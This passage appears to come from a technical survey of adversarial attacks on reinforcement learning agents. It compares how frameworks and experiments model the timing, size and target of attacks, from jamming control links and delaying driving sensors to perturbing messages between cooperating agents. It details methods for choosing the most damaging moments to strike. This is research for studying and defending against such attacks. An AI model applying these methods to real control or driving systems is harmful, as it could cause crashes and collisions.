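A tempo function that depends only on the state of the environment cannot enforce a budget. This problem doesn't arise with the five-step robot because it visits each state once, so marking only the bridge guarantees a single strike. But if a delivery robot passes the same junction ten times in an episode, a fixed rule attacks there every time or never. Attacking with probability 0.1 at each pass gives one strike on average, but none in about 35% of episodes and two or more in about 26%.

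As before, adding the number of remaining strikes to the state fixes this. But the transition function must then reduce this number after each strike, so a function meant to describe the environment also describes the attacker. A limit on the total size of the changes requires a further revision, because Δᵢ is constant but would have to shrink as the attacker used up its allowance.

Other restrictions on timing also require memory. *Understanding Minimal Time Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) argues that attacks on scattered critical moments assume an attacker who can interfere at any time, which is often unrealistic. An intruder may instead gain access once and keep it for several consecutive steps. To model this, the state must record whether that period has begun and how many steps of it remain. For an illusory attack, the state may also need to include the victim's full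 history.

The notation is still correct, since a large enough state can hold any such record. But it doesn't show what to record, and that choice determines whether the problem is tractable. Recording only the number of remaining strikes keeps it tractable, whereas recording the full history makes the number of states grow exponentially with the length of the episode.

### What a common notation gains

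Separate parameters make differences between experiments visible. Huang and colleagues, for example, used ε = 0.001 for two different kinds of cap. In the terms of the 2023 framework, one attack has Δ = 0.001 and a scope of the whole input, while the other can have Δ = 1 and a scope of about 28 values. A paper that had to specify Θ, Δ and Σ would have to state this difference and report the attack rate.

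A common notation also makes it easier to find untested combinations. Standen and colleagues expected attacks on a small patch of an observation to do less harm than attacks of similar magnitude on the whole observation, but found no paper comparing the two. They also proposed studying attackers who switch from one agent to another during an episode, since an agent's influence on its team changes over time. Defenders might use the terms too, since the tempo of a periodic attack could help them identify and remove later strikes.

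These benefits depend on other researchers adopting the notation and on every symbol being defined, not on theorems. The missing definitions of α and φ are therefore more than cosmetic faults.

### How far "rarely modelled" holds in late 2026

The table compares the frameworks described so far. "Through" means that a framework can express a choice but only as part of another term.

| Framework | Tempo | Magnitude | Location |
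|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MDP, POMDP, DEC-POMDP | None | None | None |
| Stochastic game, with full or partial views | Opponents act at every step | None | Through the choice of opponents |
| State-adversarial MDP (Zhang and colleagues) | Every step | Set B(s) | Through B(s) |
| Blended actions (Tessler and colleagues) | Every step | Blend α | None |
| Random takeover (Tessler and colleagues; Klima and colleagues) | Fixed probability | No limit | None, or an agent picked by chance |
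| Strike budget (Lin and colleagues; Fan and colleagues) | Chosen, at most Γ strikes | No cap in the basic formula | Through the choice of steps |
| Resource budgets (Lu and colleagues) | Chosen, within each attacker's budget | None | Which attacker strikes which victim |
| Price per action (Mguni and colleagues) | Chosen, at a cost | No separate limit | Through the choice of steps |
| Limited departures (Mannor and colleagues) | Chosen, at most D times | Set of permitted departures | Through that set |
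| Meta-MDP (McMahan and colleagues) | Whenever B permits | Set B | Through B, by state and channel |
| Information rate (Russo and Proutiere) | Combined with magnitude | Combined with tempo | None |
| Illusory attacks (Franzmeyer and colleagues) | Through a limit on the whole episode | The same limit, with a per-step cap in experiments | None |
| Partial control (Liu and colleagues) | Fixed probability ε | No separate limit | One other agent |
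| Jamming bounds (De Persis and Tesi) | Frequency and duration | None, as a transmission either arrives or fails | The communication link |
| Observation-adversarial game (Standen and colleagues) | Θᵢ and α | Δᵢ | Σᵢ, with a tempo function for each agent |
| Action-robust game (Standen and colleagues) | Θᵢ and α | Δᵢ | A tempo function for each agent |
| Message game (Standen and colleagues) | Probability Θᵐ | Δᵐ | Σₐ, Σₘ and k |

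It is no longer true that tempo alone is "rarely modelled", and the claim was doubtful even in 2023. By then, researchers had limited an attacker's timing by the number of attacks, their cost, their detectability and the duration of jamming. Among the frameworks in the table, only those of Standen and colleagues give tempo, magnitude and location separate terms. In 2012, Mannor and colleagues modelled all three without separate terms and provided an algorithm. They were studying modelling errors, not attacks on trained policies, which may be why the two literatures had so little contact.

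In 2026, Standen and colleagues wrote that they knew of no published work on the tempo of attacks against multi-agent reinforcement learning. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is a counterexample. Its attack targets one agent and then the teammates that come to its defence. A temperature T controls how strongly the attacks concentrate on critical steps, and m controls how many agents the follow-up attack hits. The narrower claim that nobody had studied the timing of attacks on messages between such agents may still be right.

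Single-agent work has also begun to treat time and scope together. *A Framework for Adversarial Analysis of Decision Support Systems Prior to Deployment* (2025), from the research organization MITRE, uses a purpose-built strategy game called CyberStrike to rank attacks by the time step and the position in the observation at which they occur. It provides a method for testing a policy but does not formally model what an attacker may do.

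Location remains the least developed of the three. Most rows of the table omit it or include it only through another term. As late as November 2025, *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025) criticized some earlier attacks for having no effective way to select which agent to target. Theoretical work also continues to build on the state-adversarial MDP, which has no separate term for tempo. In September 2026, *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) extended that model to account for history.

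## Whether a few attacks do as much harm as constant attack

If an attacker must strike at nearly every step to do serious harm, a model can assume constant attack with little loss and doesn't need a separate term for tempo. In Atari experiments by Lin and colleagues, attacking a quarter of the steps did as much harm as attacking all of them, which suggested that timing matters. Later experiments on robots, vehicles and games gave mixed results.

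Part of the disagreement comes from confusing how many attacks are needed with when they have to come. A few attacks may be enough to make a policy fail even if their timing doesn't matter, and timing may greatly change the damage even in a task where only a long attack does serious harm.

### Short attacks on machines that fall over

Very short attacks can badly disrupt some simulated robots. *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a learned attacker limited to between one and five steps. To reduce the reward significantly, it needed one step on a one-legged hopper, two on a pole-balancing task, three on a two-legged walker and five on the half-cheetah, a running robot. A step lasts about 4 milliseconds, so the longest of these attacks took about 20 milliseconds.

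These numbers roughly follow how easily each robot falls. A fall normally ends the episode for the hopper and the walker, so they earn no further reward. The standard half-cheetah task does not end when the robot falls, so it can stumble and carry on.

In *Understanding Minimal Time Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Krish and Rahmati limit the attacker to one short run of consecutive steps. On simulated robots with continuous controls, their attack, SequΛ, drastically reduced performance and was as effective as attacks spread over separate moments. They also found situations in which attacking at sporadic key moments didn't do enough damage. This is a problem for timing rules that score each step separately, because attacking a step that looks critical can do no harm if the robot has time to recover before the next attack.

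Haroon and colleagues tested how much an attacker gains by choosing when to attack. Their attacker jams the link between a controller and a machine, which then keeps following the last command it received. At each decision, the attacker either lets the next command through or jams the link for one to eight time steps of 0.04 or 0.05 seconds each. The attacker learns from a reward that rises as the machine strays from its target, falls with the amount of jamming and includes a bonus for a crash.

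They compared this attacker with two simple ones. The periodic attacker jams for four ticks at every other decision. The greedy attacker predicts one tick ahead and jams for as long as it can whenever the deviation is about to grow. The table gives the average jamming time in episodes that ended in a crash. The target was a standard linear controller that sends a new command at every tick.

| Machine | Periodic | Greedy | Learned |
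|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1.40 s | 1.08 s | 1.14 s |
| Pole on a cart | No crashes | 0.89 s | 0.88 s |
| Quadrotor moving in a plane | 1.99 s | 2.07 s | 0.76 s |

On the pendulum and the cart, the learned attacker jammed continuously from the first tick of every episode until the crash, so choosing when to attack added almost nothing. It needed about as much jamming as the greedy attacker but was more reliable, crashing the pendulum in every episode, compared with 87% of episodes for the greedy attacker and 3% for the periodic one.

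The attacker needed few attacks, however. The attack lasted 22 ticks, or 0.88 seconds, which is less than 2% of the 50 seconds the cart can run when nobody jams it. The attack looks constant only because the episode ends so soon. A paper that reported only the attack rate would give nearly 100%, without showing how short the attack was.

On the quadrotor, the learned attacker typically waited one tick, split its jamming into 1.8 blocks on average and crashed the quadrotor in every episode. The greedy attacker jammed almost continuously, used 2.7 times as much jamming and succeeded in only 58% of episodes. Haroon and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of ways the quadrotor can fail, since it crashes if its tilt, height or sideways position goes too far. Brief pauses may also help the attacker, because they let a new command through and the attacker can then freeze the quadrotor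 on a worse command than the old one.

How much timing helped the attacker also depended on the controller. Haroon and colleagues repeated the tests with learned controllers that choose how long to wait before the next command. Against one that waited about 0.3 seconds on average, the attacker on the cart needed 0.40 seconds of jamming, compared with 0.91 for the greedy attacker. In a typical episode, it did nothing for about a quarter of a second while the pole drifted, then jammed until the pole fell. So timing can help an attacker even on a simple machine if the controller leaves long enough gaps between commands.

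Against two of the learned quadrotor controllers, the periodic attacker caused crashes with roughly half as much jamming as the learned attacker used. The learned attacker was therefore not optimal against those controllers, and its results don't show the least jamming needed to cause a crash.

### Growth during an attack and recovery after it

Haroon and colleagues also derive a minimum number of jammed ticks, which helps to explain why consecutive attacks can work where scattered ones fail. Let V measure how far the machine is from its target, in such a way that the controller reduces V whenever a command gets through. During a jammed tick, V can grow by a factor of at most G², where G depends on the machine and the length of a tick. Starting from V₀, N jammed ticks can raise V to at most V₀G²ᴺ. A crash requires V to reach a critical value V_c, so

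N ≥ ln(V_c/V₀) / (2 ln G)

For the pendulum, G is 1.22 and ln(V_c/V₀) averages 3.29, so a crash requires at least 9 jammed ticks. The minimum is 3 for the cart and 5 for the quadrotor. These minimums hold for any schedule, at least in the linear approximation used in the proof. The true requirement may be much higher. When Haroon and colleagues jammed from the start in a single block, they needed 30 ticks to crash the pendulum or the cart in 95% of episodes, and a block of 80 ticks crashed the quadrotor in only 91%.

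Every tick without jamming multiplies the upper limit on V by a factor below 1, so for a given number of jams, the limit is highest when they are consecutive. The split attack on the quadrotor does not contradict this, because the result applies to the limit, not the actual deviation.

Suppose a machine's deviation starts at 1, grows by half at each attacked step, shrinks by 40% at each clean step and causes a crash when it reaches 10. Six consecutive attacks cause a crash, since 1.5⁶ is about 11.4. If the attacker strikes every other step instead, each pair of steps multiplies the deviation by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, and the machine never crashes, even after a thousand attacks. A regular pattern of attacks must cover more than about 56% of the steps for the deviation to grow over time. De Persis and Tesi's condition for stability under jamming sets a similar threshold.

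The five-step robot has no such dynamics, since a single error on the bridge is fatal. Scattered, well-timed attacks are ideal against the robot but useless against the machine in the example.

### Agents with a memory

An agent's memory can also carry errors forward. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this on the Dreamer family of agents, which learn a world model that predicts how their surroundings will change. These agents turn each camera image into a compact internal state, combine it with what they remember and choose an action from the result. A false image can therefore affect later decisions even if the action taken at the time is harmless.

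Zhang, Tan and colleagues studied tempo by attacking every frame, half of the episode, or one frame in every two, four or six. They used four tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated control problems. The attacker had white-box access and could change each pixel by only a limited amount at each step. Its five kinds of attack aimed to shift the agent's choice of action, make that choice more random, lower the agent's estimate of future reward, displace its internal state, or make its predictions disagree with its observations.

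Their score averages the return over caps from 0 to 0.12, on a scale where 1 means a perfect return at every cap. The table gives the results for R2-Dreamer, which was the most robust overall of the benchmark's four agents. The middle column is the average over the five kinds of attack.

| Frames attacked | Score under attack | Score with random noise |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| First half of the episode | 0.71 | 0.94 |
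| Second half of the episode | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Every second frame | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Every fourth frame | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Every sixth frame | 0.95 | 0.96 |

Constant attack did by far the most harm. Attacking half as often roughly halved the gap between a deliberate attack and random noise, from about 0.4 to 0.18. Halving the rate again reduced the gap to 0.02. The harm therefore largely disappeared somewhere between attacking one frame in two and one in four, rather than falling in proportion to the number of attacks. Zhang, Tan and colleagues explain that clean frames correct the agent's internal state if they arrive often enough.

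Older experiments by Kos and Song fit this explanation. *The Faults in Our Pi Stars* (2018), a survey of security in reinforcement learning, describes them, although it classes them as attacks during training. Altering only one frame in every N was not very effective. Computing a new perturbation at every tenth frame and reusing it on the frames in between was almost as effective as the original attack. An attacker can therefore avoid most of the computation, but the attack's effect still depended on altering the frames in between.

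In the Dreamer experiments, attacks in the first half of the episode did more harm than attacks in the second half, although both covered the same number of frames. The difference was larger for another agent, Dreamer-InfoNCE, which scored 0.64 when attacked in the first half and 0.76 when attacked in the second. Corrupted memory is one explanation, but an early attack also leaves more time for the reward to fall. An arm knocked away from its target early in the episode has to travel back whether or not the agent's memory is corrupted. Resetting the agent's internal state when the attack stops would help separate the two causes. If performance then recovered quickly, memory would be the main cause.

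These results conflict with the one-step attack on the hopper less than they seem to. Episodes in the DeepMind Control Suite run for a fixed time, so an agent that loses its balance can recover and keep earning reward. The attacks on one frame in four or six also followed a fixed pattern, whereas the attacker in the 2020 study learned which steps to attack. The benchmark shows that infrequent attacks at regular intervals do little harm to these agents, but not what the same number of attacks would do at the worst moments or all in a row.

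### A budget and a choice of sensor

In driving, a collision is as final as a fall, but a car is not unstable like a balanced pole. Xiong and Chang (2026), in *STA*, allowed an attacker up to 30 attacks in an episode of at most 50 steps. Their Split Temporal Adversary replaces one sensor's current reading with its own reading from ten steps earlier, so the camera image and the numerical data, such as speed and planned route, come from different moments.

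At each step, the attacker sees the victim's observations, the action the victim would take without interference, and the number of attacks left. One part of its policy decides whether to attack, and another chooses which sensor to delay. During training, the attacker is rewarded only when there is a collision, and the part that chooses the sensor learns only from steps where an attack took place.

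Xiong and Chang tested it in dense traffic in the CARLA driving simulator, running 50 episodes for each of five random seeds. PPO and SAC are policies trained with two standard algorithms, and DARRL is a policy trained to resist the worst changes to its observations. The table gives the share of episodes that ended in a collision.

| Attack | PPO | SAC | DARRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
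| Random moments, one random sensor delayed | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.4% |
| Random moments, both sensors delayed | 12.0% | 5.2% | 6.8% |
| Learned moments, small changes to the observation | 16.8% | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| Split Temporal Adversary | 35.6% | 18.2% | 18.6% |

Delaying a random sensor at random moments had almost no effect, although it used nearly the whole budget. The Split Temporal Adversary caused far more collisions with 24 to 26 attacks on average. On a driving policy built on a vision-language model, which interprets both images and text, it caused collisions in 62% of episodes, while none of the other attacks exceeded 2%. The Split Temporal Adversary delayed only the camera images for that policy, so the choice of sensor cannot explain the difference, and timing probably does.

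For the other three policies, the attacker chose both the moment and the sensor, so the experiment does not show how much each choice contributed. It also does not show that a few attacks are enough, because 24 attacks cover about half the steps in even the longest episodes, which last 50 steps, and Xiong and Chang did not test an attack at every step. Attacking at every step might even do less harm, because a camera that is always ten steps late shows the policy a steady stream of old images, while switching between old and current images also produces sudden jumps.

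In the left-turn experiments of Fan and colleagues, by contrast, two to four attacks did about as much harm as constant attack, or more. Their attacker chose what acceleration or braking to induce. Delaying a sensor gives an attacker much less control over the car, so it may need many attempts to cause a dangerous error.

### When a timed attack does more harm than a constant one

Some researchers report timed attacks that do more harm than constant ones, which seems to contradict the argument that the worst constant attack is at least as harmful as any timed attack with the same cap. In *Strategically-Timed State-Observation Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Qiaoben, Zhou and colleagues (2021) trained an attacker to choose which frames to attack in continuous control tasks, while a separate, fixed adversary supplied the perturbations. The timed attack did more harm than the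 same kind of attack on every frame.

The fixed adversary explains how this can happen. An attacker who decides when to apply its perturbations can skip those that happen to help the victim, whereas one who applies them at every step cannot. The worst constant attack, which can also leave an observation unchanged, has the most freedom of all. For the victim's return, this gives

worst constant attack ≤ best timing of a fixed perturbation rule ≤ the same rule at every step

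Qiaoben, Zhou and colleagues compared the second and third of these quantities, so their result does not refute the bounding argument, which compares the first with the second.

*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021), a companion paper, gives an example of a perturbation that helps the victim. An agent crosses a grid to reach a reward of 1, and its best route passes through a state where it must move right. The agent can reach the worst outcome, a reward of −1, only by making the same move from the same state. An attack that always pushes the agent away from its preferred action makes this move less likely and so protects it from the worst outcome. An attacker who leaves that state alone and interferes afterwards can do more harm.

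Their own attack avoids this problem. It first trains a policy to earn as little reward as possible in the victim's environment, then alters observations so that the victim copies that policy. It doesn't need to alter an observation when the victim would take the harmful action anyway.

Attacks with the same cap can also differ greatly in strength, as the earlier comparison on the hopping robot showed. On a simulated four-legged robot, Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues measured returns ranging from 5,528 under random noise to −841 under their own attack. A good timed attack will therefore do more harm than constant attack if the comparison uses one of the weaker constant attacks.

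*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks on policies trained with four algorithms on the Atari game Breakout. Whether a few attacks or constant attack did more harm depended on how good the constant attack was. The average return was about 395 without an attack. The table gives the average over the four policies under attack.

| Attack | Steps attacked | White-box | Black-box |
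|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | All | 36 | 124 |
| Strategically-timed attack | Some | 54 | 69 |
| EDGE | Some | 46 | 59 |
| AAT | All | 7 | 23 |

The fast gradient sign method did more harm than either timed attack when the attacker had full access to the victim, but less than both when the attacker had to work from a substitute network. AAT, which He and colleagues designed, did the most harm in both settings. It attacks at every step, takes earlier perturbations into account and estimates their effect on future reward.

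The middle rows don't show how much timing contributes, because the attacks also compute their perturbations differently. The gradient method, He and colleagues suggest, does badly without access because its perturbations fit the substitute too closely, a problem unrelated to timing. But the table shows how easily comparison with a weak constant attack can make timing look more effective than it is.

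### The measurement that would settle the question

None of these experiments gives the harm from the best possible attack at every attack rate. For an episode of L steps, let V(k) be the lowest return an attacker can force with at most k strikes, choosing both when to strike and what the victim sees. The share of the possible harm that k strikes can do is

H(k) = [V(0) − V(k)] / [V(0) − V(L)]

For the robot with the bridge, H(1) is 87%. If the bridge were an ordinary step, each strike would add 20%. For the unstable machine in the example, if only a crash counts as harm, H(k) is 0 for up to five strikes and 100% for six or more. Constant attack is then an exact substitute for a limited attack if the attacker can strike at least six times, and completely misleading otherwise.

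On a small problem, the recursion over remaining strikes and the planning method of McMahan and colleagues, with a strike count added, both give V(k) exactly. With a large network, the attacker has to learn, so the result is only an estimate. The 2020 study of short attacks trained a separate attacker for each limit, which is close to the right design, but it stopped at five steps. A full test would train attackers for limits up to L, keeping the cap and the knowledge of the victim the same throughout.

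Two checks would show whether the search for the best attack failed. The return should never rise as k increases, because an attacker can leave strikes unused. At k = L, the learned attacker should do at least as much harm as the strongest known constant attack. Researchers should also divide k by the planned length of the episode rather than its actual length. Otherwise, a jammer that crashes a cart in under a second will count as a constant attacker.

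Comparing random, periodic and consecutive attacks that use the same number of strikes, k, and the same method of choosing perturbations would show how much the harm depends on timing. If randomly timed strikes did nearly as much harm as the best-timed ones, the number of strikes would be enough to describe the attacker's tempo. If they did much less, the model would also have to include how the attacker chooses when to strike.

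## How well the most damaging moments can be predicted

An attacker with only a few strikes has to recognise a good moment when it arrives, without knowing what will come later. The budget equation identifies such moments exactly, but only in problems small enough to solve. For large networks, researchers use methods that need less computation. They compute scores from the victim's outputs, simulate what an attack would cause, or train a second agent to learn when to strike.

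### Scores computed from the victim's outputs

Under a threshold rule, the attacker computes a score at every step and strikes when it exceeds a fixed value. This takes little computation, because one pass through the victim's network gives all the numbers needed, but it requires white-box access or a good copy of the victim. The strategically-timed attack of Lin and colleagues uses a threshold rule, and Standen and colleagues (2026) list five others. The table shows all six scores for the five-step robot. The robot's Q-values for the right and wrong actions are 5 and 4 at step 1, 3 and −10 on the bridge, and 1 and 0 at step 5.

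| Score | Formula | Step 1 | Bridge | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | max(Q) − min(Q) | 1 | 13 | 1 |
| Top-two difference | max(Q) − second-highest Q | 1 | 13 | 1 |
| Variance | Σ (Q(a) − mean(Q))² / (number of actions − 1) | 0.5 | 84.5 | 0.5 |
| Maximum | max(Q) | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Max–min ratio | max(Q) / (1 + min(Q)) | 1 | −0.33 | 1 |
| Skew | 3 (mean(Q) − median(Q)) / σ(Q) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

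Here σ(Q) is the standard deviation, which Standen and colleagues use in place of the variance. It ranks the moments in the same order.

The range, the top-two difference and the variance are all largest on the bridge. The maximum is highest at step 1, because the robot has the most reward left to earn then. The max–min ratio is lowest on the bridge, where the large negative Q-value changes the sign of the denominator. The skew is zero everywhere, because the mean and median of two numbers are equal.

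With more than two actions, the range and the top-two difference can differ. Suppose a car can take either of two good lanes, each worth 5, or hit a barrier, worth −10. The range is 15, but the top-two difference is 0. The range is the better score for an attacker who can steer the car into the barrier. If the attacker can only push the car away from its first choice, the top-two difference is better, because the car will probably take the other lane and lose nothing.

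Xiao, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an altered observation does more harm in a state where the Q-values have a higher variance. Their proof assumes that a higher variance goes with a larger loss from the attack, which need not be true. For example, if four actions have Q-values of 4, 4, 0 and 0, the variance is 5.3 and the worst error reduces the value by 4. With Q-values of 5, 2.5, 2.5 and 0, the variance falls to 4.2, but the worst error reduces the value by 5.

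Their experiment does not settle the matter, because it used variance to choose which frames to compute the perturbation from, not when to attack. In TORCS, a driving game, they computed a single perturbation from a fifth of the early frames and added it to every later frame. The perturbation did more harm when computed from high-variance frames than from low-variance ones, but both attacks covered the same steps.

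### High value or low value

In *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, Kos and Song (2017) timed their attacks using the victim's estimate V(s) of its future return. They struck when V(s) exceeded 1.4, reasoning that a Pong agent with a high estimate is about to score. This took about 120 strikes per episode and did much more harm than striking every tenth frame, which took about 125. Both attacks used the same kind of perturbation, capped at the same size, so the comparison is good evidence that timing matters, although it covers only one game.

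*Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (2022) proposes the opposite rule, attacking when the expected future reward V(s) is below a threshold. A running robot in a low-value state may be about to fall, so a small perturbation could be enough to topple it.

Both rules can work, because the value of a state and the damage done by a mistake there may be related in opposite directions in Pong and on a running robot. But neither rule measures that damage. The values for the five-step robot are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, with the bridge in the middle, so no threshold in either direction selects the bridge alone. The maximum score has the same weakness, since max(Q) is the value of the state for an agent that always takes its best action.

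### Simulating the outcome

An attacker with a model of the environment can estimate the cost of a mistake by simulating it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues do this in the critical point attack, one of two methods in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The attacker first trains a network to predict the next state from the current state and action. At each step t, it predicts the state M steps ahead if the victim acts normally. It then repeats the prediction for every possible sequence of N forced actions, with the victim acting normally afterwards, and strikes if some sequence satisfies

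| T(s′ₜ₊ₘ) − T(sₜ₊ₘ) | > Δ

where m stands for M, s′ is the predicted state after the attack, s is the predicted state without it, and T is a measure of danger that the attacker designs for each task. In TORCS, T was the car's distance from the centre of the road. The attacker tried 200 steering angles for a single step and looked three steps ahead. Its predictions of which moments were critical were right 81.5% of the time.

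In 2020, the critical point attack needed far fewer strikes than the range rule. In TORCS, it needed one strike, compared with about 80 for the range rule in an episode of 400 steps. It needed two strikes on both Pong and Breakout, while the range rule needed six on Pong and five on Breakout.

In the driving game, an attacker using the range rule tended to strike on straight roads. There, the victim strongly preferred one action because driving earned a lot of reward, but a steering error did little damage. The critical point attack struck when the car was near a corner. The victim in this comparison produced action probabilities, and a strong preference for one action does not necessarily mean that another would be much worse.

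These counts assume an attacker with almost complete control. Sun and colleagues computed perturbations with a method they describe as always able to produce the chosen action. Their results therefore measure how well the attack finds important moments, not whether an attacker limited to tightly capped perturbations could exploit them.

Simulation also takes much more computation as N grows. With 200 steering angles, there are 40,000 possible sequences of two actions and 8 million of three. The attacker has to know enough about the task to define T. Using the predicted reward instead would avoid this, but Sun and colleagues found that those predictions became inaccurate over longer periods. Because the formula uses an absolute value, an attack that moves a badly placed car back towards the centre of the road can also score highly.

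### Training an agent to choose

Sun and colleagues' second method, the antagonist attack, needs no measure of danger. It trains a second agent that observes the state and returns a number p and a target action. If p exceeds 0.5 and the attacker has strikes left, the attacker forces the victim to take that action. The second agent's reward is the negative of the victim's, so it learns by trial and error which moments are damaging. On Pong and Breakout, the antagonist attack needed three strikes, one more than the critical point attack.

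This agent's policy depends only on the state of the environment. Unlike Fan and colleagues' later attacker, it does not observe how many strikes remain, so it cannot become more selective when only one is left.

*Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise trains a second agent to decide at each frame whether to attack. It compares this agent with evenly spaced attacks and the range rule on five Atari games. The comparison favours the agent because every method is scored by the reward that only the agent was trained to maximise.

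*Enhanced Adversarial Strategically-Timed Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2020) compared timing rules by how much reward the victim earned. Its learned attacker had no access to the victim's parameters. The paper also tested a white-box rule that modifies the range by weighting each action and updating the weights during the attack. The table gives the average reward over three types of interference for victims trained with deep Q-learning.

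| Task | No attack | Random timing | Range | Learned, black-box | Weighted range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 30.2 | 22.8 | 5.2 | 6.4 | 4.2 |
| Collecting bananas | 12.1 | 10.8 | 6.9 | 7.4 | 3.2 |
| Driving a model car | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The black-box attacker did nearly as much harm as the range rule, so an attacker may not need the victim's Q-values to choose good moments. Some of the advantage over random timing could come from a larger number of strikes, because Yang and colleagues limited the random attacker to 40 strikes, while the range rule used a fixed threshold, which does not guarantee any particular number.

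Learned rules for choosing when to attack may also fail on a new policy. *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (2023) trains a network to find the states that most affect the predicted return, using only recorded sequences of states. Attacks on the states it found improved on an earlier method, EDGE, by 18.63%. But when the researchers trained the network on a single policy and used it to attack a different one, it did no better than choosing 30 states at random. They suggest one reason could be that different policies lead to different states.

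### Important moments and easy ones

Finding a costly mistake is only half of the attacker's problem, because the attacker also has to cause it. The expected harm of a strike in state s is roughly

probability that the action changes × harm if it does

and the two factors often pull in opposite directions. Let g be the gap between the Q-values of the preferred action and an alternative. When the change to the observation is small and has an L² cap of ε, it can reduce g by about ε‖∇g‖ at most, where ‖∇g‖ is the length of the gradient of g with respect to the observation. The victim switches actions only if

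g < ε‖∇g‖

A larger gap makes the mistake more damaging but also makes this condition harder to meet, so the best single strike is at the largest gap the attacker can close. With a cap of 0.2, the attacker can't close the gap at the five-step robot's bridge. An attacker who followed the range rule would waste its only strike there, when a strike at any other step would have made the robot lose 1 point.

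The opposite mistake is to attack whenever the victim's Q-values are nearly equal across actions. *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that some attackers strike only when the variance of the Q-values is low, to stay hidden. The victim's action is easy to change at such moments, but usually because the choice of action has little effect on its return.

Standen and colleagues try to account for both factors with a rule that uses gradients. They choose a loss L that rises as the victim moves towards a harmful action. For each message from agent j to agent i, they then add up how strongly L responds to each number in the message:

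P(i, j) = Σ | ∂L / ∂mⱼ,𝒸 |

where mⱼ,𝒸 is the c-th number in the message. The attacker selects the k messages with the highest scores for each agent, chooses the agent with the highest total as the victim, and strikes if that total exceeds the threshold φ.

The choice of L determines which moments score highly. The usual, untargeted loss only pushes the victim away from its preferred action. The worst-action loss, which Standen and colleagues call the maximum loss, pushes it towards the action with the lowest Q-value. Their weighted loss is a compromise:

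L = Σ w(a) ln p(a)

where p(a) is the probability that the softmax function gives to action a, and the weight w(a) is that action's gap divided by the sum of all the gaps.

With only two actions, the untargeted and weighted losses change the observation in the same direction, because moving away from one action means moving towards the other. But they score different moments highly. Let p be the probability of the preferred action. The gradient of the untargeted loss has size (1 − p)‖∇g‖, so the score is low when the victim is confident. The gradient of the weighted loss has size p‖∇g‖, so the score is high when the victim is confident and its output is sensitive to the message. Neither gradient directly measures whether the attack can close the gap.

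### The 2026 experiments on messages

Standen and colleagues tested these rules in five environments. In the navigation game, three agents with a limited view try to meet at one location on a grid. In the two versions of PredatorPrey, three predators cooperate to catch six randomly moving prey, and the second version adds diagonal moves. In TrafficJunction, agents on crossing routes choose only whether to stop or go, with a 10-point penalty for each collision. The small version has one junction and up to five agents, and the large version has four junctions and up to 20.

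The agents either shared their observations or used RIAL, a method for learning to communicate with a small set of messages. Standen and colleagues tested each combination at attack rates of about 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, for a total of 30 scenarios. The L² cap on each altered message was 1. For agents that shared their observations, the table gives the average return at each attack rate, from lowest to highest.

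| Environment | No attack | Gradient, weighted loss | Gradient, worst-action loss | Range | Maximum | Max–min ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 1.56 | 1.97, 1.46, 0.70 | 1.98, 1.39, 0.48 | 2.04, 1.52, 0.72 | 1.62, 0.98, 1.26 | 1.56, 1.16, 0.81 |
| PredatorPrey | 42.4 | 39.6, 35.7, 31.5 | 38.8, 34.6, 31.4 | 40.7, 37.8, 36.2 | 41.7, 38.1, 33.8 | 40.5, 37.5, 36.9 |
| PredatorPrey, diagonal | 35.6 | 24.0, 21.7, 17.1 | 28.6, 24.0, 19.4 | 26.2, 23.5, 20.3 | 25.7, 23.6, 20.8 | 27.0, 22.8, 20.2 |
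| TrafficJunction, small | −1.33 | −3.62, −8.77, −18.09 | −3.24, −9.82, −18.30 | −2.78, −8.03, −16.64 | −2.76, −4.15, −3.65 | −1.42, −1.54, −1.48 |
| TrafficJunction, large | −28.2 | −169.8, −210.6, −190.4 | −152.2, −218.4, −177.6 | −110.5, −188.7, −261.1 | −68.8, −58.0, −43.6 | −29.1, −29.4, −29.2 |

The small TrafficJunction game shows most clearly that an attack can change the victim's action without doing much harm. Attacks timed by the max–min ratio changed the action every time but barely affected the return. At a rate of 0.75, attacks timed by the range changed the action only 54% of the time but reduced the return to −16.64. Attacks timed by the skew rule also did almost no harm in either version. With two actions, the skew score is always zero apart from rounding errors, so it cannot identify dangerous moments.

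Some attacks helped the victims. In the navigation game, attacks timed by the range at a rate of 0.25 raised the return from 1.56 to 2.04, and the gradient rules had nearly the same effect. Standen and colleagues attribute this to imperfect training, which left the agents with habits that a forced change of action could improve on. Imperfect training undermines every rule based on Q-values, because the gap between Q-values measures how much a mistake would reduce the return only if the victim's estimates are accurate.

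Attacking more often sometimes did less harm. In the large TrafficJunction game, collisions under the gradient rule with the worst-action loss averaged 11.9 at an attack rate of 0.25, 18.0 at 0.5 and 14.1 at 0.75. An attacker who timed attacks optimally could have skipped the extra ones. The gradient rule was therefore far from optimal at the highest rate, where the range rule caused 22 collisions.

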